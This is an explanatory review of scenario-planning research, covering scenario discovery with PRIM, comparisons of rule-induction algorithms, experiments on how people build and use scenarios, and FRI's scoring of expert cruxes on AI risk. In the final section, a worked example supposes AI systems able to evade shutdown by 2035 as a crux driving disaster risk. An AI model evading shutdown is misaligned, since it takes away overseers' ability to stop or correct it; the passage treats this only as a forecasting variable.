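1. Analysts list the uncertain inputs of a simulation model, such as river flow, population growth and the cost of desalination, and run the model many times with different combinations of values.
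2. They set a failure threshold, such as a water shortage in more than one year in ten, and mark every run in which the plan crosses it.
3. They use an algorithm to find a few input ranges in which the failures are concentrated.
4. If necessary, they repeat the search for another policy, another threshold or the failures that the first search missed.

For the third step, most analysts use the patient rule induction method (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every run. It then repeatedly trims a thin slice, often 5% of the remaining runs, from one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the runs that remain. At the end, it can add slices back if this improves the result. The inputs whose ranges have been trimmed become the scenario's dimensions.

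Analysts judge a box by two measures:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all failures}}\qquad\text{density}=\frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all runs in the box}}$$

Coverage here means the share of failures that fall inside the box, whereas for diversity it meant the share of states that appear somewhere in a scenario set. Suppose the agency's plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and the algorithm finds a box with low river flow and fast population growth that contains 180 runs, 150 of them failures. Coverage is 150/200 = 75%, and density is 150/180 = 83%. Outside the box the plan fails in 50 of 820 runs, or 6%, so the two inputs separate the dangerous futures from the safe ones fairly well.

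The analysts could trim the box further, perhaps to 100 runs with 96 failures. Density would rise to 96%, but coverage would fall to 48%. PRIM produces a series of such boxes and the analysts choose one, so the method still involves judgement. The analysts usually spread their runs across the possible values without knowing how likely each value is, so a density of 83% doesn't mean that the plan has an 83% chance of failing if the river runs low and the population grows fast.

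### Two water-planning cases

Groves and Lempert (2007) applied the approach to California water management in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. They looked for the scenarios most important to decision makers' choices and compared them with those in the California Water Plan. The state had prepared the plan's 2005 edition over five years and about 200 meetings, with a 65-member advisory committee and a wider review group of 350.

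This re-analysis was circular in the same way as the CIB scores of the IPCC storylines, because an algorithm that searches for failures has an advantage over people who wrote their scenarios for other purposes. A public plan may also need scenarios that hundreds of participants accept as fair descriptions of the state's future, and a search for failures doesn't test whether participants would accept them.

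A later study of the Colorado River found dimensions that a workshop might not have chosen. *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV* (Lempert 2016), a talk on climate impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, describes how analysts worked with seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal water agency for the American West. They used the client's existing river model to test strategies in 24,000 futures, which combined about 1,000 climate projections with several demand projections and different behaviour by future decision makers. The model produced 26 measures of performance, including water supply, energy, recreation and the environment.

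The river's average flow over fifty years and its flow in the driest eight-year period best explained when the current management plan was vulnerable. Demand and the other uncertainties mattered less. A workshop group might well have chosen supply and demand as its axes. It might also have rejected the analysts' pair, because planners normally want independent axes and a river with a low average flow tends to have worse dry spells. But the two conditions can call for different responses. Large reservoirs may carry a region through eight dry years, but they can't make up for fifty years of low flow.

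The analysts used the two dimensions to define four scenarios: business as usual, two for adaptive strategies, and a "transformative" scenario in which even the adaptive strategies failed. They then worked out how probable the business-as-usual and transformative scenarios would have to be for each type of strategy to be the best choice. These thresholds help decision makers because people who disagree about whether a disaster has a 30% or a 60% chance can still agree on a strategy if both numbers are on the same side of the threshold. The usual workshop scenarios don't offer this advantage because they have no probabilities attached.

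### What users preferred

Parker and colleagues ran two behavioural experiments on the results of scenario discovery, and interviewed experts about qualitative and quantitative scenarios. The experiments concerned a weakness of PRIM, whose boxes have sides parallel to the input axes and so fit badly when failure depends on a combination of inputs.

For example, a plan might fail when population growth and water use per person add up to more than 1.4, with each on a scale from 0 to 1 and all values equally likely. The failures then fill a triangle in one corner of a chart of the two, and no rectangular box matches it.

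| Rule for the scenario | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs above 0.7 | 50% | 100% |
| Both inputs above 0.6 | 78% | 88% |
| Both inputs above 0.5 | 94% | 68% |
| Sum of the inputs above 1.4 | 100% | 100% |

Analysts can solve this problem by rotating the inputs, which means replacing them with weighted combinations before running PRIM. In this case the rotated rule is simpler and more accurate. Planners could call the sum "growth in demand" and use it as an axis. But a rotation might also combine population growth with the interest rate, and it would be hard to explain what a high value on that axis means.

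In the experiments, users preferred the more accurate and simpler scenarios that rotation made possible, but mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar. This is useful evidence about how people understand dimensions that coverage and density scores could not provide. However, the experiments tested only versions of scenario discovery's output, so they don't show how model-found scenarios compare with those from a workshop.

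In interviews about both kinds of scenario, the experts considered the qualitative ones easier to understand and most useful for scoping, the early stage at which planners decide what a problem includes. They thought the quantitative scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing among them. These answers suggest it would be sensible for a group to discuss the problem first and for analysts to use a model once there are specific options to compare.

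They are still opinions about usefulness, though, and the experts in Seaver's experiment had more faith in the less accurate procedure.

### Comparisons between algorithms

Researchers have compared scenario discovery algorithms with one another more systematically than they have compared scenario discovery with workshops. But ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, criticise even these comparisons as ad hoc. Each of the four comparisons they know of used its own test cases and measures, so the results are hard to combine. The test cases also often suited a specific algorithm. Dalal and colleagues (2013), for instance, tested rotation on ten artificial data sets deliberately built with failure regions at an angle to the inputs, which is the problem rotation is meant to solve.

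Ter Horst and colleagues propose a workflow that begins with standard artificial data instead of a policy model, so that the analyst knows the true failure region. The region can take eight shapes, five in two dimensions and three in three dimensions, with tilted or curved edges. Analysts can blur the edges, because real models rarely have a sharp line between success and failure, and can add irrelevant inputs to bring the total to 30 dimensions. An algorithm has to do well on the simple shapes before analysts try it on harder ones, and they use it on real policy models only after that.

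To demonstrate the workflow, they tested HHCART(D), an algorithm that can cut the data at an angle, against PRIM and CART, an older method that repeatedly splits the data in two. Each shape had 10,000 points and moderately blurred edges.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
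| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM still appears to be the best choice. On the rectangle, HHCART(D) actually scored slightly higher than PRIM on both measures, so their verdict depends on a third criterion, interpretability. The single region that HHCART(D) found for the barbell, for example, takes four inequalities to describe, each of which mixes the two inputs.

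They admit that there is no straightforward measure of interpretability. Analysts use substitutes such as the number of inputs in a rule or the number of regions. ter Horst and colleagues cite Peter Schwartz, who popularized the workshop method and advised using no more than three or four regions with two or three uncertainties each. These counts are easy to compute, but they don't capture what mattered to the users in Parker and colleagues' experiments. For example, a rule that adds population growth to water use per person has the same number of inputs as one that adds population growth to the interest rate.

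Given these scores, planners should also treat the edges of a model-found scenario as approximate. Even on a plain rectangle with only two inputs, PRIM's box missed about a fifth of the relevant points, and about a fifth of the points inside it weren't relevant.

### From one failure region to a set of scenarios

The original form of scenario discovery produces one set of failure conditions, but planners usually want several scenarios. Analysts can get more scenarios by defining several kinds of failure and searching for the conditions behind each. They can also group model runs with similar outcomes and search for the inputs that lead to each group.

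Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, take the second approach, grouping runs by how several outcomes develop over time. Analysts more commonly look only at the last value of one outcome, which can hide important differences. Their example is a protest movement. A movement that turned violent and then collapsed might end with as few active members as one that never grew, but the police would have needed very different plans for the two. The case demonstrates the technique but not its value to the police, because the movement is fictional and Steinmann and colleagues say their model is not fully validated.

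They want a scenario set to be diverse, plausible and comprehensive, and complain that researchers have done little to evaluate model-generated sets after producing them. They warn that such scenarios may not differ in ways that people recognise. A clustering algorithm may separate two groups of runs that look the same to a police chief. Scenario discovery therefore doesn't guarantee a diverse set, and analysts who want one can combine it with the diversity-based selection described earlier.

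Steinmann and colleagues also give the main theoretical argument for using a simulation model. People reason badly about systems with delays, feedback and gradual accumulation, so a group that relies on mental models may miss the scenarios that matter most. This argument is plausible and fits the Colorado result, but it supports using a simulation model only if the model represents those processes better than the group does.

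They think their evaluation methods could help planners combine model-based scenarios with intuitive logics, but they didn't test this. One simple way would be to translate each workshop scenario into model inputs, run the model, and see which group of outcomes the scenario falls into. If all four scenarios fell into just two groups, the workshop's axes would be producing less variety than they seemed to. If one group contained no workshop scenario, the participants could discuss whether they had overlooked that kind of outcome or the model was wrong.

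### Dimensions outside the model

If the water agency's model has no input for a court ruling that closes a pipeline, the analysts won't find that scenario, however many times they run the model.

Lempert replies that analysts should test strategies repeatedly, and ask each time which factors outside the model would break them. In the Colorado case, this process suggested adding signs of change from outside the river basin, and economic models, for instance to study wider use of water markets. This is good practice, but people have to answer the question by judgement. A workshop would be an obvious place to ask it, but its participants might overlook the same things as any other workshop group.

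Lempert also describes a public meeting where someone asked the planning director of Southern California's Metropolitan Water District whether he trusted the climate models. He said he didn't necessarily trust the models, but did trust the agency's contingency plans. His answer makes sense if the worry is that the model's inputs have the wrong values or probabilities, because the analysts have tried a wide range of them. It is much less reassuring if the model leaves out something important, because none of the tests included it.

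The method also requires a model that people accept. Steinmann and colleagues assume that they can build one that all the relevant stakeholders consider useful. River managers have had such models for years, but for many social and political questions, building one would be the hardest part of the project.

### Dependence on the policy and the threshold

A plan that relies on river water will fail in droughts, while one that relies on desalination may fail when electricity is expensive. The two plans therefore have different scenario dimensions, even though both are for the same region and the same future.

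The failure threshold can matter just as much. Suppose growth in demand adds between 0 and 10 percentage points to a region's water shortage, with every value equally likely. Drought is independent of demand and adds nothing in four fifths of runs. In the worst fifth, it adds between 0 and 8 points, again with every value equally likely. The table compares two boxes, one containing the runs in which demand adds more than 7 points and the other containing the tenth of runs with the worst droughts.

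| A failure is a shortage above | Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | High demand | 79% | 100% |
| 7% | Severe drought | 23% | 89% |
| 10% | High demand | 61% | 16% |
| 10% | Severe drought | 75% | 60% |

With a threshold of 7%, an analyst would choose demand as the first dimension, but at 10% drought is clearly the better choice for the same region, because no run fails without a drought. Steinmann and colleagues likewise warn that the choice of threshold affects everything that follows and deserves substantial attention.

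According to *New Methods for Crafting Locally Decision-Relevant Scenarios*, this dependence is a strength because the tools let scenarios emerge from stakeholders' deliberation, supported by analysis, instead of serving as inputs to it. The stakeholders' own goals can then determine the threshold. This works well for an agency with a specific plan and an agreed standard of service. If stakeholders disagree about what counts as failure, analysts can repeat the search with several thresholds and keep the dimensions that appear every time. But the method doesn't help people who need scenarios before they have a policy to test, or who are writing for many users with different decisions. A workshop group also has to define the issue of concern first, but it can do so much more loosely.

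### Whether knowing the conditions helps

*Seeing the forest for the scenarios*, a paper on energy models, argues that linking uncertain inputs to groups of scenarios offers limited insight for decisions, because nobody can anticipate how those inputs will turn out. It recommends organising scenarios around outcomes that policymakers can influence, such as the share of electric vehicles.

The Colorado study suggests a reply. Its adaptive strategies combined early actions with trends to monitor and further actions to take if conditions worsened. The planners didn't need to predict the river's flow, but they did need to know to monitor it. This works when a dimension changes slowly enough for planners to respond. Knowing that a plan depends on whether a sudden crisis occurs is little use unless they can prepare for it. The objection is also partly about a different task. Organising scenarios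 around electric vehicles helps a government see what it could choose, whereas scenario discovery helps it see what could go wrong with a choice.

Users also have to understand the analysis. The National Research Council's *Sustainable Water and Environmental Management in the California Bay-Delta* (2012) lists several practical obstacles to robust decision making, the planning approach that includes scenario discovery. Analysts have to adapt existing models to run far more times than usual, learn unfamiliar statistical techniques, and make sure that decision makers and stakeholders understand the results. With the same effort, a small organisation could hold several workshops instead.

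### Who produced the evidence

Most of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Lempert helped develop scenario discovery and co-wrote the California study, the experiments on rotation and the earlier paper that proposed rotation. Kwakkel, one of the three researchers behind the 2026 workflow, created the most widely used software for PRIM, the algorithm that performed best.

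This doesn't make the findings wrong, and some of them were unwelcome to the developers. Parker and colleagues reported that qualitative scenarios were easier to understand and that users mostly liked rotation only for similar inputs, and stressed the importance of formal evaluation. ter Horst and colleagues reported that the promising new algorithm didn't outperform the established ones, and published their code so that others can repeat the test. Lempert also co-wrote *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), which reports an experiment on actual choices, but the experiment compared scenarios with forecasts, not with workshop scenarios.

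## What have experiments with scenario builders and users found?

Experiments have found that scenarios can change which strategies people choose and how they judge investments, at least on the same day. Researchers know much less about whether it matters how scenarios are built. None of the experiments discussed here compared dimensions chosen in a workshop with dimensions chosen another way, and several did not use random assignment.

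### Choosing a strategy

In the fisheries experiment by Gong and colleagues, participants used a decision-support tool to recommend a management strategy that had to meet several objectives under great uncertainty. The tool encouraged all of them to explore many options. It showed some participants alternative scenarios and the others best-estimate probabilities, which Gong and colleagues call forecasts.

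The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but participants with scenarios more often picked robust strategies, which perform well over the full range of uncertainties. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to worst-case futures.

A robust strategy isn't always better. Someone who trusts the probabilities and can survive a bad year might reasonably prefer a strategy with a higher average catch. But the result suggests one way dimensions could matter. Users can only pay attention to the worst cases in the set, so if the axes leave out the future in which the fish stock collapses, a fragile strategy may look robust.

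*Overcoming strategic persistence* reports a related effect in a business simulation game. Strategic persistence is the tendency to keep using a once-successful strategy after conditions have changed. Multiple scenario analysis helped players switch, mainly by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, though the effect depended on their past performance. Players had to change strategy to succeed, so the game couldn't test whether the analysis would also lead people to abandon a strategy they should keep.

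### Experts' judgement of real investments

The studies by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, involved people who might use scenarios in their work. The researchers held day-long workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. The agencies invited shippers, carriers, government planners and other experts to judge investments in infrastructure such as highways, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The project team had already written four scenarios with the two-axes technique. The first two workshops followed these steps:

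1. Experts answered a questionnaire about whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, while balancing the types of organisation. The experts read their scenario, discussed it with the others assigned to it, and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it.
3. They answered the questionnaire again.
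4. All the groups met, compared their verdicts across the scenarios, and answered it a third time.

At the port, experts changed 288 of 404 judgements after working with a single scenario. The table shows the direction of those changes.

| Group's verdict on the investment in that scenario | Became more favourable | Became less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 39 (63%) | 23 (37%) |
| Wasteful | 22 (31%) | 48 (69%) |
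| Neither | 75 (48%) | 81 (52%) |

A scenario therefore seems to shift judgement toward its own content. However, the verdicts came from votes by the same experts who answered the questionnaire. Someone who has come to favour a new rail line will probably vote for it and then endorse it in the questionnaire, so the table partly compares people's answers with their own earlier votes. Comparing the questionnaire answers of experts assigned to different scenarios would have been more convincing.

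The workshops also had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. People who answer the same questionnaire twice often give slightly different answers, and even a one-step shift in confidence counted as a change. The port questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the transport department's had four, which may help explain why experts changed 71% of judgements at the port and 56% at the department. In both places, they changed only about 36% of the judgements they had been most confident about. Phadnis and colleagues think the experts may have discounted scenarios that didn't fit their expectations, but also point out that an expert who already supports an investment with full confidence can't become more favourable to it.

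In the federal workshop, 27 experts chose among four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to allocate money to the whole category. After considering several scenarios, the experts chose the least flexible strategy less often (50% of choices, down from 65%) and the second most flexible more often (23%, up from 12%).

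The shift is sizable, but the statistical test treats all 351 pairs of answers as independent when each expert supplied 13 of them. The researchers had also led a discussion about which investments held up across the scenarios, so the experts may have inferred that flexibility was the right answer.

Every scenario in the project came from the same technique, so the study can't show whether other axes would have led to different advice. It does suggest that they might have, because the axes determine which futures experts read about. If reading about a future with busy ports makes experts more willing to fund a port, then the choice of axes can affect what they recommend.

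### Confidence and framing

Two earlier experiments, both summarised by Phadnis and colleagues, reached opposite conclusions about whether scenarios make people less sure of their judgement. Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, with a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after a scenario exercise, but the experiment had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to make long-range forecasts, for example of world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

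Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change in experts' confidence. At the port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, although the experts had changed 198 of the 285 judgements compared. The researchers conclude that scenarios may not cure overconfidence among experts.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Schoemaker measured uncertainty about a quantity, while Phadnis and colleagues measured confidence in a recommendation. A planner might widen her range for future freight traffic and remain just as sure that the port needs a new crane, because the crane would pay for itself anywhere in that range. An experiment that measured both in the same people could show whether this explains the different results.

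Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how an option is described, for example as 80% likely to succeed or 20% likely to fail. They randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategic planning tools did.

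The result on framing is stronger than the one on decision quality because, according to Phadnis and colleagues, participants rated their own decisions. Including a partial process was a good idea, since it can help show which steps produce a benefit.

### People who write scenarios

Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022), in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, examined the scenarios people write after learning the cone of plausibility, a technique from intelligence analysis. Analysts list what drives a situation, make an assumption about each driver, write a baseline scenario, and then vary the assumptions to get alternatives. Participants wrote scenarios for the six months after a hypothetical Turkish ban on Syrian refugees entering the country.

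Participants wrote three scenarios on average, which could be described as a baseline, a best case and a worst case. Dhami and colleagues scored the scenarios on completeness, relevance to the context, plausibility, coherence and transparency about the order of events. The scenarios were more likely to score highly on coherence than on any other criterion. Best, worst and baseline cases did not differ in quality, but scenarios participants wrote first were more likely to score highly on relevance and transparency than later ones.

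If people can already write coherent stories after some training, cross-impact balance (CIB), which mainly improves consistency, may address the wrong weakness. However, the coherence scores don't show whether the stories would also pass the CIB test. The later scenarios were weaker, but in an intuitive-logics workshop, different sub-groups can write the four stories at the same time, so no story has to come last.

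The three typical scenarios also suggest that participants thought mostly in terms of better and worse outcomes. But two bad outcomes can call for very different responses. Refugees might gather at a closed border, for example, or take a more dangerous route. A set with only one worst case can't show both unless the writer puts them in the same story. A good starting point for an experiment on dimensions would be to test whether people who first pick two axes describe more kinds of bad outcome.

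In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami applied similar criteria to another method, Simple Scenarios. Individuals or groups can learn it quickly, and defence and security organisations often use it. But separate evaluations can't establish which technique is better, because their participants and tasks may differ.

A direct comparison of techniques would need raters who agree with one another. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) developed a method for scoring crisis-management scenarios on creativity and other criteria, and checked with scholars and practitioners how well raters agreed. Good agreement would make a comparison more reliable, but it wouldn't show that high-scoring scenarios lead to better decisions.

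*IDEAS for Strategic Technology Management* (Piirainen, 2010) evaluates IDEAS, a scenario method that Piirainen designed for organisations with limited time and money. Participants use group-support software and a modified version of the two-axes rule. Piirainen tested the method in experiments and then in two case studies, and collected questionnaires in the experiments and the first case study. He concludes that the method is useful and effective. Because he evaluated the method as a whole, his results can't show whether its way of selecting axes helped.

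### Plausible, probable and surprising

Workshop organisers ask for plausible extremes because they want participants to look beyond what is likely. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, notes that plausibility is widely treated as a criterion for effective scenario work, although little is known about how users assess it. Other researchers have found that people compare a scenario with what they already know. If so, users' plausibility ratings will favour familiar futures, and researchers who use those ratings to compare methods will penalise methods that produce more imaginative scenarios.

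In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether the word "plausible" makes a difference. They recruited 264 university graduates through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave them a short training session. Participants then saw diagrams of the driving forces behind two outcomes, the monthly number of Covid-19 deaths in England and the median British house price, along with a recent value for each. They gave a high and a low value for each outcome at a date several months ahead. The researchers randomly varied whether the instructions asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values, and whether a diagram was simple or complex.

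The table shows the average gap between participants' high and low values.

| Wording | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Covid deaths, simple diagram | Covid deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

The word "surprising" clearly widened the range for house prices, but the Covid result is much weaker. With the complex diagram, "surprising" produced a slightly narrower range than "plausible". The large average for the simple diagram has a standard deviation of more than 124,000, so a few enormous answers probably account for most of it. A wider range also isn't necessarily better, since anyone can widen it by naming an absurd number.

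Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people understand "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way, but the evidence is mixed. The two words produced similar ranges for Covid deaths, while "plausible" produced a significantly wider range for house prices (p = 0.039, apparently in a one-sided test). Participants also answered a questionnaire about the meaning of their assigned word. Statements about probability and plausibility formed a single group among participants given "surprising", but separate groups among those given "plausible" or "probable".

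The experiment is still a good model for testing scenario methods, because it changes only one instruction in one stage of the workshop. That stage comes just before participants rank the clusters by impact and uncertainty, so wider extremes could make some clusters look more uncertain and change which two become the axes. Derbyshire and colleagues didn't test the ranking, however.

### The argument about experiments

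Two years earlier, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, had called for many more experiments of this kind. They note that researchers have tested few of the many approaches to creating scenarios. Case studies, which dominate the field, can show how an organisation's thinking changes over time, but it is hard to tell from them which part of an exercise caused the change.

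Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar, argued in 1977 that laboratory experiments leave out the complex surroundings that determine how organisations behave, so researchers have to study real organisations. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that a scenario exercise may have effects that none of its steps would have alone. They defend testing the steps separately by comparing it to medicine, where doctors test a drug on its own even when they expect it to work best alongside social support, and can then test the two together.

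They also recommend combining experiments with case studies. They cite Audia and colleagues, who first used archives to study companies that kept their strategies after radical changes in their industries, then ran an experiment in which participants faced the same task but saw either good or bad figures for past performance. The archival study suggested that success had made managers persist, and the experiment confirmed that success can have this effect.

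The most obvious practical problem is that most scenario experiments have used students, while actual users are often executives with years of experience. Some tasks have also had little to do with the participants' work, such as Schoemaker's question about Olympic medals. A company could hardly assign its own executives at random to do a scenario exercise or skip it, since the two groups would talk to each other.

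This objection matters more for some questions than others. Framing bias affects many kinds of people, so a result from students may well apply to managers. But choosing axes requires knowledge of the subject, so students who rank the uncertainties facing a port may choose badly with any method. Derbyshire and colleagues (2025) defend their online sample by citing research in which 20 survey experiments had similar results with representative samples and with volunteers from a comparable platform. That research supports applying results from online samples to the general public, but it doesn't show that port managers would respond the same way.

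A 20-minute online session also leaves out the days of discussion in which participants might change their minds or defer to the boss. Experiments with real groups are possible, but they need many people. Derbyshire and colleagues calculated that they needed 249 individuals across their six conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. If each observation were a group of six, the same calculation would give a total of 1,494 people, though fewer might be enough if groups varied less than individuals do.

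The 2023 paper argues that the individual is still the right unit of analysis, because scenario planning is supposed to change how people think. That is a good reason to measure individuals' views, but each group still counts as only one observation when researchers calculate how certain the result is.

Four commentaries raise further objections, which Derbyshire and colleagues answer in a published reply. Salo worries that researchers will hold scenario exercises that nobody needs just to have something to test, and notes that the required sample size grows quickly when researchers test which procedures work in which settings. Rowland and Spaniol fear that experiments will divide the field. Derbyshire and colleagues concede most of Salo's point but welcome some division, since open disagreement can help a field develop.

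Phadnis suggests field experiments, in which real experts work on real decisions in familiar surroundings. For his own workshops, agencies provided experts and real investments but couldn't spare anyone for a control group. Researchers could address this by giving every expert scenarios but varying how the team chose the axes. Every expert would then take part in the exercise, and researchers could directly compare ways of choosing dimensions.

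Schoemaker's commentary returns to his earlier suggestion that scenarios widen people's ranges through the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, although it can't be. Derbyshire and colleagues treat the results of Phadnis and colleagues as evidence against this explanation, and report that they didn't find the effect in their own experiment. Schoemaker objects that the studies differed too much to support that conclusion. He has a point about the workshops, which measured confidence in recommendations and so didn't directly test whether people overrate the likelihood of detailed stories. Derbyshire and colleagues argue more broadly that no single experiment should decide the matter and that evidence should accumulate across different settings. This is reasonable, but gathering that evidence will take a long time in a field with so few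 experiments.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that people may benefit mainly from taking part in developing scenarios. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, a case study of AI-assisted scenario generation, cites the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden's view that scenarios take hold only if people have some part in developing them. If that is right, an experiment in which people receive scenarios they did not help develop will miss much of the effect. Axes that participants chose themselves could even be more useful to them than better axes chosen by someone else.

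The evidence so far suggests that people can be influenced by scenarios they didn't build. The transport experts worked with scenarios that the project team had prepared, and the participants in the fisheries experiment used a ready-made tool. Building scenarios might still have an additional effect. Researchers could test this by giving a workshop's scenarios to its participants and to similar people who hadn't attended, then comparing the two groups' recommendations immediately and several months later.

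The same issue would affect any comparison of scenarios written by language models with scenarios written by people, though none of the studies discussed here made one. A fair test would have to measure what the participants learned, as well as having raters who didn't know the author score the scenarios for coherence, diversity and originality. A model's scenarios might score higher on all three and still be less useful to an organisation whose managers would have learned more by writing their own.

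### What the experiments varied

Of these researchers, Parker and colleagues came closest to testing the choice of dimensions. They compared scenarios with original and rotated inputs, which changed the dimensions that users saw, but both versions came from scenario discovery. None of the ten studies in the table set out to compare two ways of choosing dimensions, such as a workshop vote and a model search.

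| Study | What the researchers compared | Main outcome | Tested the choice of dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | Before and after a scenario exercise | Width of ranges around forecasts | No |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Scenarios and a control group | Confidence in forecasts | No |
| Meissner and Wulf | Full process, partial process and a control group | Framing bias and decision quality | No |
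| Phadnis and colleagues | Before and after one or several scenarios | Recommendations, confidence and preference for flexibility | No |
| Parker and colleagues | Original and rotated inputs | Users' preferences | In part, within scenario discovery |
| Gong and colleagues | Scenarios and forecasts | Choice of robust strategies | No |
| *Overcoming strategic persistence* | Use of multiple scenario analysis in a business game | Change of strategy | No |
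| Piirainen | Evaluation of IDEAS as a whole | Questionnaire answers | Not separately |
| Dhami and colleagues | Types of scenario, and earlier and later ones | Five quality criteria | No |
| Derbyshire and colleagues (2025) | Three wordings, and simple and complex diagrams | Gap between high and low values | No |

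## How are AI scenario axes derived from expert cruxes?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts, has collected and scored experts' cruxes about AI risk. None of the AI projects discussed here turned the highest-scoring cruxes into scenario axes. The UK Government Office for Science has published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030, but analysts and experts chose the scenarios' dimensions by judgement.

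### From a large question to a pair of axes

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Analysts choose a large question with a definite answer, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and ask each expert for a probability.
2. They collect candidate cruxes from interviews or debates, and reword each one so that somebody could settle it with a yes or a no by a fixed date.
3. Each expert estimates how likely a yes is, and how likely the larger outcome would be after a yes.
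4. Analysts score each crux by how much its answer should change the forecasts.
5. They turn the highest-scoring cruxes into axes, with yes and no as the two ends.

In the third step, analysts don't have to ask what the expert would think after a no, because the other answers imply it. Let *p* be the expert's probability of the outcome, *c* the probability of a yes, and $p_1$ the probability of the outcome after a yes. The probability after a no is then

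$$p_0=\frac{p-c\,p_1}{1-c}$$

The fourth step is harder because a crux can be important in two ways. Its answer might change one person's forecast a lot, or it might explain why two people's forecasts differ.

### Two experts and two cruxes

Suppose two experts estimate the chance that AI will cause a major disaster by 2050. Crux C is whether AI systems will be able to evade shutdown by 2035. Both experts think a disaster has a 25% chance if C holds and a 1% chance if it doesn't, but expert A gives C an 80% chance and expert B only 10%. Their forecasts are therefore

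$$0.8\times 25\%+0.2\times 1\%=20.2\%\qquad 0.1\times 25\%+0.9\times 1\%=3.4\%$$

The gap is 16.8 percentage points. Once they learn whether C holds, they will both say 25% or both say 1%, so the gap will disappear.

Crux D is whether two major powers will go to war by 2035. Both experts give this a 30% chance. A war would raise both forecasts, but expert A would still be much more worried than expert B.

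| | C, expert A | C, expert B | D, expert A | D, expert B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 80% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of disaster after a yes | 25% | 25% | 48.2% | 9.0% |
| Chance of disaster after a no | 1% | 1% | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Forecast now | 20.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 3.4% |
| Share of the expert's uncertainty removed | 8% | 28% | 19% | 12% |

For expert A, D is more than twice as informative as C. But a yes on D would widen the gap to 39.2 points and a no would narrow it to 7.2, so the expected gap is 16.8, the same as now. C closes the whole gap but leaves expert A with most of her uncertainty, because a 25% chance of disaster is still far from certainty either way.

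The last row of the table uses FRI's measure, the value of information (VOI). It is the average improvement that an expert expects in her forecasting score from learning the answer to the crux:

$$\text{VOI}=c\,D(p_1,p)+(1-c)\,D(p_0,p)$$

$$D(a,b)=a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

*D* measures how far a forecast has moved from *b* to *a*, and gives a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than its size in percentage points suggests. FRI divides VOI by its highest possible value, which is what the expert would gain from learning whether the disaster happens. The result is the share of uncertainty removed.

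FRI uses the value of discrimination (VOD) for the gap between two people. VOD is their current disagreement, $D(a,b)+D(b,a)$, minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. A positive VOD means the two people should move closer together, and a negative VOD means they should move further apart. They may disagree about how likely a yes is, so FRI converts their probabilities to odds and takes the geometric mean. For C, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 9, which gives a combined probability of 40%.

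C removes all the disagreement on this measure too. D increases it by about 13%, although the average gap in percentage points stays the same. Whether a question counts as narrowing or widening a disagreement can therefore depend on the scale used.

### FRI's adversarial collaboration

FRI tried this with real experts in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4 became available. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI worked together for eight weeks. The 11 "skeptics" were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent forecasting record. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

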